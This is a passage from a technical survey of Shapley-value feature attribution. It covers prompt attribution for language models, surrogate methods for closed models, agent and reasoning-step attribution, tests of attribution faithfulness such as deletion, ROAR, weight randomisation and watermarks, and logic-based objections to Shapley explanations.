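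Symmetry and the null player axiom hold only conditionally. If a word's measured contributions are all zero, its value is zero, but random answers make this unlikely even for a word that the model ignores. In both full versions, a word's value uses one random draw per coalition, so storing answers does not make it less noisy. If repeated scores of one coalition have a standard deviation of 0.1, each value in a ten-feature prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.02, even when all 1,024 coalitions are scored. If the total is 0.5, the average value is only 0.05.

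Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise. The values then approach the Shapley values of the expected score, which satisfy all the axioms. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is in use.

The sliding window computes Shapley values among neighbouring features while everything outside the window stays visible, then averages over the windows. With a window of two in the three-patch game, each patch gets 1/2, so the total is too high. Interchangeable features can also get different values because they have different neighbours. (The paper's own counterexample wrongly treats the features outside the window as absent, but the corrected numbers still violate both axioms.)

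Naudot and colleagues tested the four versions on GPT-4.1 mini by asking it to name a likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Each symptom was a player, and v was the similarity between embeddings of the answers. In their charts, the version with stored answers agreed most steadily with the first row of the table, removing one symptom at a time gave erratic agreement, and the sliding window fell between them. Running time grew exponentially for the two full versions and roughly linearly for the others.

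The reference run in this test was itself noisy. The test also measured agreement by cosine similarity, which can be high even for different attributions when all the values are positive. For example, attributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with a map that gives all three features 0.2.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Many commercial models return text without its probabilities. Comparing answers still works, but the model must generate a new answer for every coalition. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the closed model only once to get its answer, then uses a smaller open model to compute the probability of that answer for partly masked prompts. It fits a LIME-style regression to the resulting scores, which could also serve as v for Shapley values.

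In one study, researchers took answers from GPT-4o mini and scored them with an open Qwen model. For each of 50 exam questions, they labelled the five most influential words by hand. The Qwen model's top words overlapped with these labels more than those of an earlier method that calls GPT-4o mini each time (0.36 against 0.25 in intersection over union). But the chance that the Qwen model ranked a labelled word above an unlabelled one was only 0.56, against 0.43 for the earlier method and 0.5 for a random ranking.

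The resulting heatmap shows how the open model would reach the answer. It applies to the closed model only if both models use the prompt in a similar way. A simple check is to delete the top-ranked sentence and ask the closed model again.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses a surrogate for black-box models. It distinguishes attribution, which measures what influenced an answer, from asking a model to explain itself, which produces a justification of the answer.

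### Risk scores from company filings

A user can also ask the model for a number directly. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risks described in companies' annual filings from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extremely high risk). They treated each heading in the risk section as a player and removed it by deleting all the text under it. They averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs.

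Two of the filings came from Silicon Valley Bank for 2022, the year before it collapsed, and Wells Fargo for 2024. After sorting both banks' risks under the same headings, Chen and Guo obtained these values:

| Heading | Silicon Valley Bank | Wells Fargo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rate and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Regulatory and legal | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Operational and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
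| Strategic and external | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Wells Fargo's larger regulatory share fits the enforcement actions that followed its fake-accounts scandal. The evidence from Silicon Valley Bank is weaker than Chen and Guo suggest. They attribute its collapse largely to bonds that lost value as interest rates rose and to a rush of withdrawals. Those are market and liquidity risks, but credit risk got a larger share of the score. ChatGPT-5.2's training data also probably included the collapse, so the rating may partly reflect hindsight.

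Both banks scored 10.0, the maximum, so the total does not distinguish the bank that failed from the one that didn't. The ceiling also distorts the shares, because once the visible headings have raised the score to 10, another heading adds nothing.

The 95% confidence intervals on the averages are narrow, about ±0.1, but single runs vary more. Under Silicon Valley Bank's original headings, three had values near 1, and their ranks in a single run were off by nearly one place on average.

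Chen and Guo used the shoe company Crocs' 2020 filing as the baseline for its 2021 filing, so the values explain the change in risk between the two. The values total 5.33. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which they link to an acquisition and the debt that came with it. Risks from the wider economy contributed −0.70 as the pandemic eased.

### Units and cost in long prompts

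Suppose a prompt contains 2,000 words, in 100 sentences from five retrieved documents. Estimating Shapley values with words as players takes about 50,000 model calls for 25 random orders. If deletion shortens the prompt, the average call contains about 1,000 words, so the model processes 50 million words for one explanation. Using sentences as players reduces this to 2.5 million words. Using documents as players makes it possible to compute the exact values with 32 calls and 32,000 words.

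Comparing answers takes more computation, because a model can score a given answer in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token.

The filings Chen and Guo use have six or seven headings, so exact Shapley values require evaluating 64 or 128 coalitions. Chen and Guo report times of about 10 seconds for Silicon Valley Bank and 13 for Wells Fargo. The Crocs filing also has six headings but took over two minutes, because its prompt called the interface more often. The shorter runs may therefore not have made a separate call for every coalition.

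Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score whole sentences, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words, which keeps the number of units small. Because splitting changes the players, the new values need not add up to the sentence's earlier value. Their method also uses a local version of Shapley values that removes only a unit's neighbours, so the number of calls grows linearly, but it can miss an interaction between distant sentences. SPEX and ProxySPEX, which search for a few large interactions, are another option for long inputs.

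On a question-answering dataset, the local Shapley ranking and a ranking made by removing one unit at a time both scored 59.9 on a test that removes the top-ranked units. A LIME-style method scored 61.2. The practitioners in the survey had no significant preference between sentence-level heatmaps and mixed ones.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

A reader who wants to check a figure in an answer needs to know which passage supports it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, assign credit for each token of an answer to the tokens of the supplied context. Their value function does not mask the language model's input. It uses a separate nearest-neighbour model:

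1. For every token in the context, store an embedding of the words before it, together with the token itself.
2. To explain a token of the answer, embed the question and the answer up to that point, and find the K closest stored entries.
3. Let each entry vote for its own token, with closer entries counting more. For a coalition S of entries, v(S) is 1 if the votes for the answer's token at least equal the votes against it, and 0 otherwise.

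For this kind of model, an algorithm computes exact Shapley values without sampling, in time that grows with the square of the number of context tokens. Suppose K is 1 and the answer's token is "40". The closest stored entries, nearest first, have the tokens "40", "25" and "40". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The "25" gets a negative value because it blocks the more distant "40" when the nearest entry is absent.

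A context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer's token. If the context contains "forty" and the answer contains "40", "forty" gets no positive credit, even if the language model relied on it. Removing an entry also leaves information about its word in the embeddings of later entries.

Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing evidence, and a perfect score on a retrieval task. These results show that the method finds supporting text, which is what a fact-checker needs, but not that the language model used that text.

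*MaxShapley* (2025) gives credit to whole sources without rerunning the model that wrote the answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value for a key point is the highest score among its sources, so exact Shapley values are as easy to compute as for max pooling.

### Video frames against words

When a model takes both images and text, the sizes of the Shapley values can suggest how much it relies on each. MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) does this for image patches and words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) extends the idea to multiple-choice questions about videos.

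They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. The players were video frames, which they blacked out, and words, which they replaced with blank space. The value function was the logit of the correct answer's letter, and each explanation used 5,000 coalitions. A modality's share is the sum of its players' absolute Shapley values, divided by the same sum for all players. A second measure uses the average per player instead of the sum.

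The table shows results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a dataset of videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. A score of 0.33 on either measure would mean an equal division among the video, the question and the answer options.

| Model | Frames | Video's share | Video's share per player | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 56% | 38% |
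| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 44% |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video, but the Shapley shares are a poor guide to how much a model depends on it. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 both lose 26 points without video, although its share is twice as large in one as in the other.

The number of frames affects both measures. If any one of 180 near-identical frames is enough to answer a question, each gets only 1/180 of the credit, which lowers the share per player. The total share is inflated instead, because it adds up absolute values, so a frame with a true value of zero still contributes its estimation error. With 180 frames, 5,000 coalitions amount to fewer than 28 random orders of the input. A more direct comparison would treat the video, the question and the answer options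 as three players, which takes only eight model calls.

The tests that mask a whole modality are more convincing. Removing the question lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by only 6 points and raised LLaVA-Video's by 4, so the models can often pick an answer by matching the options to the video. When Pollard and Wray added ten wrong options to each question, masking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 40 points instead of 26.

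### Reasoning steps and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the value function v keeps the original steps fixed, the prompt may get little credit because the steps already repeat the prompt's content. Writing new steps for every coalition avoids this, but takes more computation and makes v noisier.

Reasoning steps can also be the players. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, asks for an answer and credits the sentence with the change. This uses only the order in which the model wrote the steps, so if two steps are each sufficient, the earlier one gets all the credit. But a fixed order also avoids deleting an early step while keeping a later one that repeats its result, which would make the early step look useless.

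*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each step's log-probability depends on every earlier step. By default it hides one step at a time, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does use Shapley values, which it assigns to the steps inside training examples. The value of each coalition of steps depends on a model trained only on those steps, so computing exact Shapley values would require retraining for every coalition.

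Agents are language models that act through tools such as a calculator or a web search. In *AgentSHAP*, Horovicz (2025) treats the tools as players and compares the agent's answers with and without them. With eight tools, the method makes about 130 calls, roughly half of the 256 needed for exact values. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones, the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. This was an easy test because the prompts had obvious matching tools, such as a stock-price tool for a question about stock prices.

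In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the players are the actions of several agents in an economic simulation. With four agents and five time steps, there are 20 actions, which can form about a million coalitions. Estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain an agent's success across many tasks instead of a single answer. The players are the steps in a file of written instructions, and v(S) is the agent's success rate on a benchmark when the file contains only the steps in S. Many steps received the same score when removed one at a time, but exact Shapley values gave them different scores.

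Testing a coalition requires running the agent on all the tasks again, so Liu and colleagues are selective about which ones they test. They start with the empty file, the full file, each step alone and each file with one step missing. They then favour coalitions that differ by one step from several they have already tested, especially where the measured contributions vary most. They acknowledge that this uneven sampling biases the estimates, which they intend for ranking the steps so that a developer can decide which ones to keep, inspect or cut.

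## Testing attributions on images and text

A developer who cuts steps from an agent's instructions based on their Shapley values needs a reason to trust the ranking. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The developer can test an attribution by comparing it with the exact Shapley values, or by checking whether its ranking predicts how the model responds to changes or whether the heatmap helps a person. Doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on another.

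For example, the exact values in the "not bad film" game are 2.5 for "not", 0 for "film" and −0.5 for "bad". Adding the words in this order in an insertion test gives scores of −1, −1 and 2. Adding "film" first, then "not" and "bad", gives 0, −1 and 2. The second ranking therefore does better on the insertion test, even though it starts with a word whose exact value is 0.

### Accuracy and repeatability

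Exact Shapley values can be computed only for small inputs, so people often check estimates for larger inputs by repeating them. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) ran KernelSHAP twice on the same images of skin lesions. The two maps of each image had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.92. SSIM compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Maps from three equally accurate classifiers differed more, by about 20% on average. Equally accurate networks can use different parts of an image, so this difference is not necessarily an error.

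Repeatability does not guarantee accuracy. DeepSHAP's maps are repeatable if the background examples stay the same, but they are only approximate.

### Why removal tests are partly circular

Insertion and deletion tests must fill in the missing pixels, just as Shapley calculations do. If both use the same fill, the test largely repeats the measurements used to compute the attribution.

Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 10. These are also the Shapley values for a baseline of zeros, so no ranking can beat theirs on a deletion test that replaces inputs with zeros. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by 1.5 on average for a and 0.5 for b. The plain gradients, 3 and 1, give the right order for this test. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the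 Baseline*, prove that for linear models in general, the best method depends in this way on how the test changes the inputs.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) measured the effect on 100 handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. SHAP used a black baseline. In the deletion test, where lower scores are better, the fill ranged from black (0) to white (1).

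| Fill in the test | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66 | 135 | 139 | 453 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 133 | 161 | 426 |
| 0.5 | 271 | 259 | 195 | 393 |
| 0.75 | 482 | 305 | 251 | 451 |
| 1 | 648 | 372 | 311 | 496 |

SHAP had the best score of all the methods tested with a black fill, but did worse than a random ranking with a white fill. With a black baseline, only the digit's white strokes can get credit, and filling them with white doesn't change the image. Expected gradients, which average over many baselines, were less sensitive to the fill.

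The same paper tested a text classifier on questions from Yahoo! Answers. SHAP again used zeros as its baseline, but the test replaced missing words with random word vectors. SHAP's insertion score was 0.07, worse than the 0.10 for a random ranking, but SHAP did better than the random ranking on deletion.

For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) states that a method that measures the effect of zeroing features should in theory score at least as well as any other on tests that track the change in probability. This claim is too strong if tokens interact, because a method that hides one token at a time can miss a pair that matters. In "1 OR 1", for example, hiding either 1 alone doesn't change the result.

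Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion rankings changed considerably with the fill, meaning the values used to replace removed pixels. The insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. An insertion test starts from an image that is all fill, so a method scores higher if the first few pixels it restores make the image look normal again. None of the existing fills they tested removed information well without making the images unrealistic.

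*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes combining rankings from many test settings to reduce the bias from any one of them. This helps only if the biases differ between settings. Averaging ten tests that all use dark fills would still favour methods with dark baselines.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar images. They describe it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The procedure is as follows:

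1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

Training exposes the new network to such fills, so a drop in its accuracy probably means that the missing pixels contained information the remaining ones lack.

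DeepSHAP did badly on this test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, and integrated gradients gave a similar result. GradCAM was much better at finding pixels the retrained network needed. Part of the gap may come from the smoothness of GradCAM's maps, because smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their performance to about GradCAM's level. With a grainy map, the removed pixels are scattered, and a retrained network can probably infer them from their neighbours.

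ROAR can also give a correct attribution a bad score because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the attribution explains. For the classifier that reads only the left eye, marginal Shapley values correctly give all the credit to that eye. But after ROAR removes the left eye, the retrained network can learn to use the right eye and be just as accurate.

The positions of the missing pixels can also reveal the label. If a method always removes the top corner from cats and the bottom corner from dogs, a retrained network can classify the images by their holes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information the altered images contain about the class, including information from the shape of the holes. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, avoid this by training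 a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, much as Covert and colleagues did for vision transformers. Random holes contain no information about the label, so the model cannot learn to predict the label from them.

### Inpainting-based tests

In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) remove whole parts of objects and fill the space with a plausible background. They use PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlines of parts such as heads and feet, and create up to 32 versions of each image with different parts missing. They then check whether a part's total attribution predicts how much removing that part lowers the score. They chose the inpainter carefully because two candidates drew the missing parts back in.

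Badisa and Channappayya tested several explanation methods designed or adapted for vision transformers, but no Shapley method. On a standard transformer, the methods differed little, with average rank correlations between attributed and measured importance ranging from about 0.30 to 0.42 (converted from the reported scores). One method did better with masked pixels than with inpainting, which suggests that masking gave it an advantage.

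Inpainting makes the test images more realistic, but it is still a removal rule, so Shapley values computed with an inpainter would have an advantage on this test over values computed with a grey baseline. The test is most informative for someone who wants to know how the model's output changes when part of an object is absent from an otherwise normal scene.

### Scrambling the network's weights

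In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that does not involve removing pixels. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or all layers in sequence starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, so a heatmap that hardly changes is of little use for debugging. Several popular methods produced maps that still showed the outlines of the image, much as an edge detector would.

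Researchers have since applied the check to several SHAP variants:

- **KernelSHAP:** In the skin-lesion study, the maps changed as more layers were randomised.
- **SHAP on images:** In the 2020 robustness paper, randomising the last layer left a rank correlation of 0.11 with the original map, the lowest of seven methods.
- **SHAP on heart recordings:** *LightX3ECG* (2022) randomised the last layer and found correlations of 0.16 and 0.18 on two datasets, which it counted as a pass.
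- **DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP:** Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that both reacted to random weights in an Inception image classifier. They computed the maps without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much that factor, which copies the input's outlines onto the map, affects integrated gradients. After randomisation, structural similarity was about half as high for maps without the factor as for maps with it. But leaving out the factor changes the method, because the attributions no longer add up to the change in output. The result also depends on the similarity measure. Rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, with or without the factor. For a BERT sentiment classifier, integrated gradients changed substantially both with and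 without the factor, so findings about images may not carry over to text.

Low correlations are hard to interpret for methods that rely on sampling. Yang and colleagues found that two KernelSHAP runs with few samples can disagree almost as much on an unchanged network as runs from before and after randomisation. A correlation of 0.11 after randomisation may therefore be low mostly because of sampling noise. The skin-lesion study is more convincing because it also measured how similar repeated runs were on the unchanged network.

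Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative random maps get close to the best possible score when the check uses structural similarity. They also argue that correct maps should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the early layers ignore a pixel, no change to the later layers can make it matter. The pixel is a null player, so its baseline or marginal Shapley value is zero both before and after the later layers are randomised. In networks such as ResNets, connections that skip a randomised layer also preserve much of the original output.

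Removal tests can reverse the ranking that methods get on the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method that did badly on that check, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that covered image regions with blurred copies.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the check. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it. On one network, this narrowed the largest gap in structural similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34. The second randomises every layer and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps directly. Even with these fixes, the check is better at detecting methods whose maps don't depend on the model than at ranking the rest.

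### Explanations computed for a chosen class

Most attribution methods, including SHAP, explain the score of one chosen class. Jethani and colleagues show that the top-ranked features can make this class look better supported than it is. In their hypothetical example, a model uses a hospital discharge summary to predict a 55% chance that a patient will be readmitted. The summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain". Since "denies" lowers the predicted chance of readmission, it ranks low in an explanation of that class. A reader who sees only the top-ranked words sees "chest pain", and the patient's chance of readmission appears to be 80%.

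The problem is more serious if the evaluator explains the true label. The choice of which features to show then contains information about the answer, so a few top-ranked features can predict the label better than the whole input. Jethani and colleagues call this *label leakage* and prove that it cannot happen on average if the attribution depends only on the input. Explaining the model's predicted class meets this condition, but the explanation can still make that class look too likely for individual inputs.

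Their alternative, SHAP-KL, changes the output being explained. Its value function measures how closely the prediction from the visible features matches the full prediction across all classes:

$$v(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)$$

A word such as "denies" can now get a high value because it helps reproduce the original 55%. The evaluation measured the average log-likelihood of the true label as more top-ranked features became visible. On heart recordings, SHAP-KL scored −0.073, compared with −0.095 for the matching version of SHAP applied to the predicted class. On retinal photographs and discharge summaries, the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best possible method on this score accounts for the whole distribution over classes, so the test matches what SHAP-KL is designed to do.

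Leakage is mainly a problem when people see or test only the top-ranked features. A full signed list of Shapley values includes the negative value for "denies", and the values add up to the change in the model's actual score. Jethani and colleagues accept that explaining one fixed class is useful for some purposes, such as finding which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing.

### Planted watermarks

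Researchers can also add a known feature to the training data and check whether the heatmap shows that the model learned to use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. One training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had none. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set.

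The networks trained with the misleading watermark used it. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained with a balanced watermark scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then applied GradientSHAP and four other methods to each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the networks' training data explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without it, and a simple edge filter produced similar maps.

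This is strong evidence that a bright watermark in such a heatmap does not prove that the network learned a shortcut. The attributions may still be correct, because the watermark also affected the output of networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC on the balanced test set fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared. Using absolute values also discards the sign, which could show whether the watermark consistently pushes a network towards "dog". A more direct check is to compare a model's scores on the same photograph with and without the watermark, which takes only two model calls.

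The study did not test Shapley values estimated by sampling, and part of the result may be specific to gradient methods. The watermark got much less attribution when bright pixels had small numerical values instead of large ones, as expected from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ with a baseline of zeros.

### Do heatmaps help people?

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tried to make image explanations easier to read by using shapes as players. Their method finds nested light and dark shapes, labels each one by size and geometry, and estimates its Shapley value with KernelSHAP. It can then produce a sentence explaining, for example, that a large elongated shape supports the prediction and a medium rectangle opposes it. In their user study, people found these explanations easy to use and preferred them to standard heatmaps.

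An explanation that is easy to read can still mislead. In MorphoSHAP, showing a shape also shows every shape inside it. If a classifier needs only a small circle inside a rectangle, showing either shape reveals the circle, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. In the resulting sentence, the rectangle and the circle would appear to support the prediction equally, although the rest of the rectangle is irrelevant.

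User studies that measure preference, including those of ShapBPT and of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, cannot detect this kind of mistake. The 2020 robustness paper similarly asked which highlighted words best matched people's intuition. If a network identifies dogs by a watermark, a heatmap that highlights the dog's face would match intuition and hide the problem. A better test would ask people to predict how the model responds to altered inputs, and compare those who saw a heatmap with those who saw only the input and the model's prediction.

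## Whether the axioms make the values an explanation

Shapley values can mislead a reader even when someone has computed them exactly and stated the units, the removal rule and the output. The uniqueness theorem shows that only one way of dividing a score satisfies the axioms, but not that dividing a score is a good way to explain it. Kumar and colleagues' dilemma over the removal rule is one reason to doubt that it is, and O-Shap argues that two of the axioms suit images badly. Several other objections also apply even to exact values.

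### What one number per word leaves out

The Shapley values for the words in "not bad film" are 2.5, −0.5 and 0. A much simpler sentiment model could add 2.5 if "not" is visible, subtract 0.5 if "bad" is visible and ignore "film". It would give the full text the same score of 2 and each word the same Shapley value, even though the two models treat "bad" very differently.

| Change in the input | "Not bad film" game | Additive model |
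| --- | --- | --- |
| Show "bad" alone | −4 | −0.5 |
| Add "bad" when "not" is visible | +3 | −0.5 |

A reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which model produced it, because the heatmap reduces the model's scores for all non-empty coalitions of tokens to one number per token. With three tokens, seven scores become three numbers, and with 14 tokens, 16,383 scores become 14.

The usual reply is to report interactions as well. The *Shapley interaction index* of players i and j measures how much more they add together than separately, averaged over coalitions T of the other players:

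$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

The index is 7 for "not" and "bad", which is the interaction from the worked example, and 0 for the other two pairs. All three indices are 0 for the additive model, so six numbers are enough to tell the two models apart.

Values for single patches and pairs can fail to distinguish two different models. In the three-patch game, where any two patches give a score of 1, patches A and B together add 1 more than they do separately if C is hidden, and 1 less if C is visible. These average to 0, as they do for the other two pairs. The three patch values and three pair values are therefore the same as for a model in which each patch simply adds 1/3. Telling the two models apart takes a seventh number, for all three patches together. Another definition, the Shapley–Taylor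 index, gives each patch 0 and each pair 1/3 in the same game, so the user also has to choose an index.

The number of values grows quickly as larger groups are included. A text of 14 tokens has 14 single-token values and 91 pairwise ones, 105 in total. An image of 196 patches has more than a million pairs and triples. Listing every group would take as many values as there are non-empty coalitions, and would only restate the model's scores. In practice, one can show only the few largest interactions, which works if those few dominate.

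Giving credit to groups of features keeps the explanation short. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one number per feature fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups instead. But if "not bad" is one player, the reader no longer learns that "bad" would count against the film without "not".

### Features that matter logically but score zero

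Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang began publishing a different kind of objection in 2023. They build small models in which one feature clearly determines the output, and show that that feature's Shapley value is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews this work and gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1.

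The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees the prediction, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not. In logic-based explanation, a feature is *relevant* if it belongs to a set of features whose values together guarantee the prediction, but no longer do if any feature is dropped from the set. Here x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

The value function averages the output over the hidden features, with every value equally likely.

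| Visible features | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Feature x₁ adds 1/4 when it joins first and subtracts 1/4 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x₂ adds 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The Shapley values therefore rank x₂ above x₁, which is the reverse of the logical ranking.

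The gap can be as large as one likes. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the two outputs for x₁ = 0 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 0 for every α, and the Shapley value of x₂ is α. Similar examples exist for continuous functions with a limited slope, so the problem does not depend on jumps.

Switching between the marginal and conditional functions doesn't help, because the features are independent, so the two functions agree. A baseline of (0, 0) gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, which still favours the wrong feature. A baseline of (0, 1) gives −1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

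None of this violates an axiom. Feature x₂ is not a null player, because it affects the average output while x₁ is hidden. The zero for x₁ comes from two effects that cancel, much as the −0.5 for "bad" comes from effects of −4 and +3. Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output, whereas relevance is about which features guarantee the output. The example does refute the common reading that a value of zero means the feature had nothing to do with the prediction.

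Some of the early papers called their results a refutation of Shapley values for explainability. The same group later traced the fault to the value function and kept the Shapley formula. Their replacement is

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a numerical output, "the prediction" means any output within a chosen tolerance. In the example, v is 1 whenever x₁ is visible and 0 otherwise, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. With this function, a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

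The repair loses much information. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so no value is negative and a heatmap cannot show evidence against a class. The values always sum to 1, whether the classifier's confidence was 51% or 99%.

Some of the axioms are also harder to justify when a game's only scores are 0 and 1. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study similar games in databases, where a set of facts scores 1 if it is enough to produce an answer and 0 if not. Adding two such games can give a score of 2, which no yes-or-no query can return, so they consider linearity meaningless there. They also question why the values should always sum to 1. A substitute axiom for yes-or-no games still singles out the Shapley value, but they see no obvious reason to require that axiom. The same reasoning seems to apply to the repaired value function for classifiers.

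### From small logical models to images and text

The cancellation carries over easily to large networks. If adding "bad" after "not" raised the score by 4 instead of 3, the word would have a value of exactly zero, even though it lowers the score by 4 without "not" and raises it by 4 after "not". An exact zero is unlikely in a trained network, but a value close to zero is plausible. The counterexamples were built to show that this can happen, so they are little evidence of how often it does.

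The repair works less well for images. The hidden pixels of a photograph could take any values, including ones chosen to fool the classifier, so probably few sets of pixels smaller than the whole image guarantee a label. If only the whole image does, the last pixel added in each order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every pixel gets the same value, so the heatmap is uniform.

nuSHAP, the group's software, avoids this by checking only a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches on those features has the same prediction. A handful of pixels may then look sufficient only because no image in the sample happens to contradict them.

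Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST digits. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top five features and gives the most weight to the highest ranks. The average was 0.84 on iris flowers, 0.37 on census incomes and 0.00 on MNIST. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong. The iris data has only four features, so even two identical rankings would score about 0.94 by the standard formula. The comparison also treats nuSHAP as correct, so it measures how much the two quantities differ but cannot show which is more useful.

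The MNIST result covers only 20 digits. The nuSHAP values of each digit's 784 pixels sum to 1, so they average 0.0013, which is less than the estimates' error tolerance of 0.0015. The top five pixels may therefore be partly noise. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of papers that rely on SHAP. That is sensible for any conclusion that depends on a value near zero, but the image evidence does not support much more.

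### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use attributions to guess what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method that is both *complete* and *linear* can support such guesses in general, and this includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average baseline output. Linearity here is weaker than Shapley's axiom, and requires only that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function.

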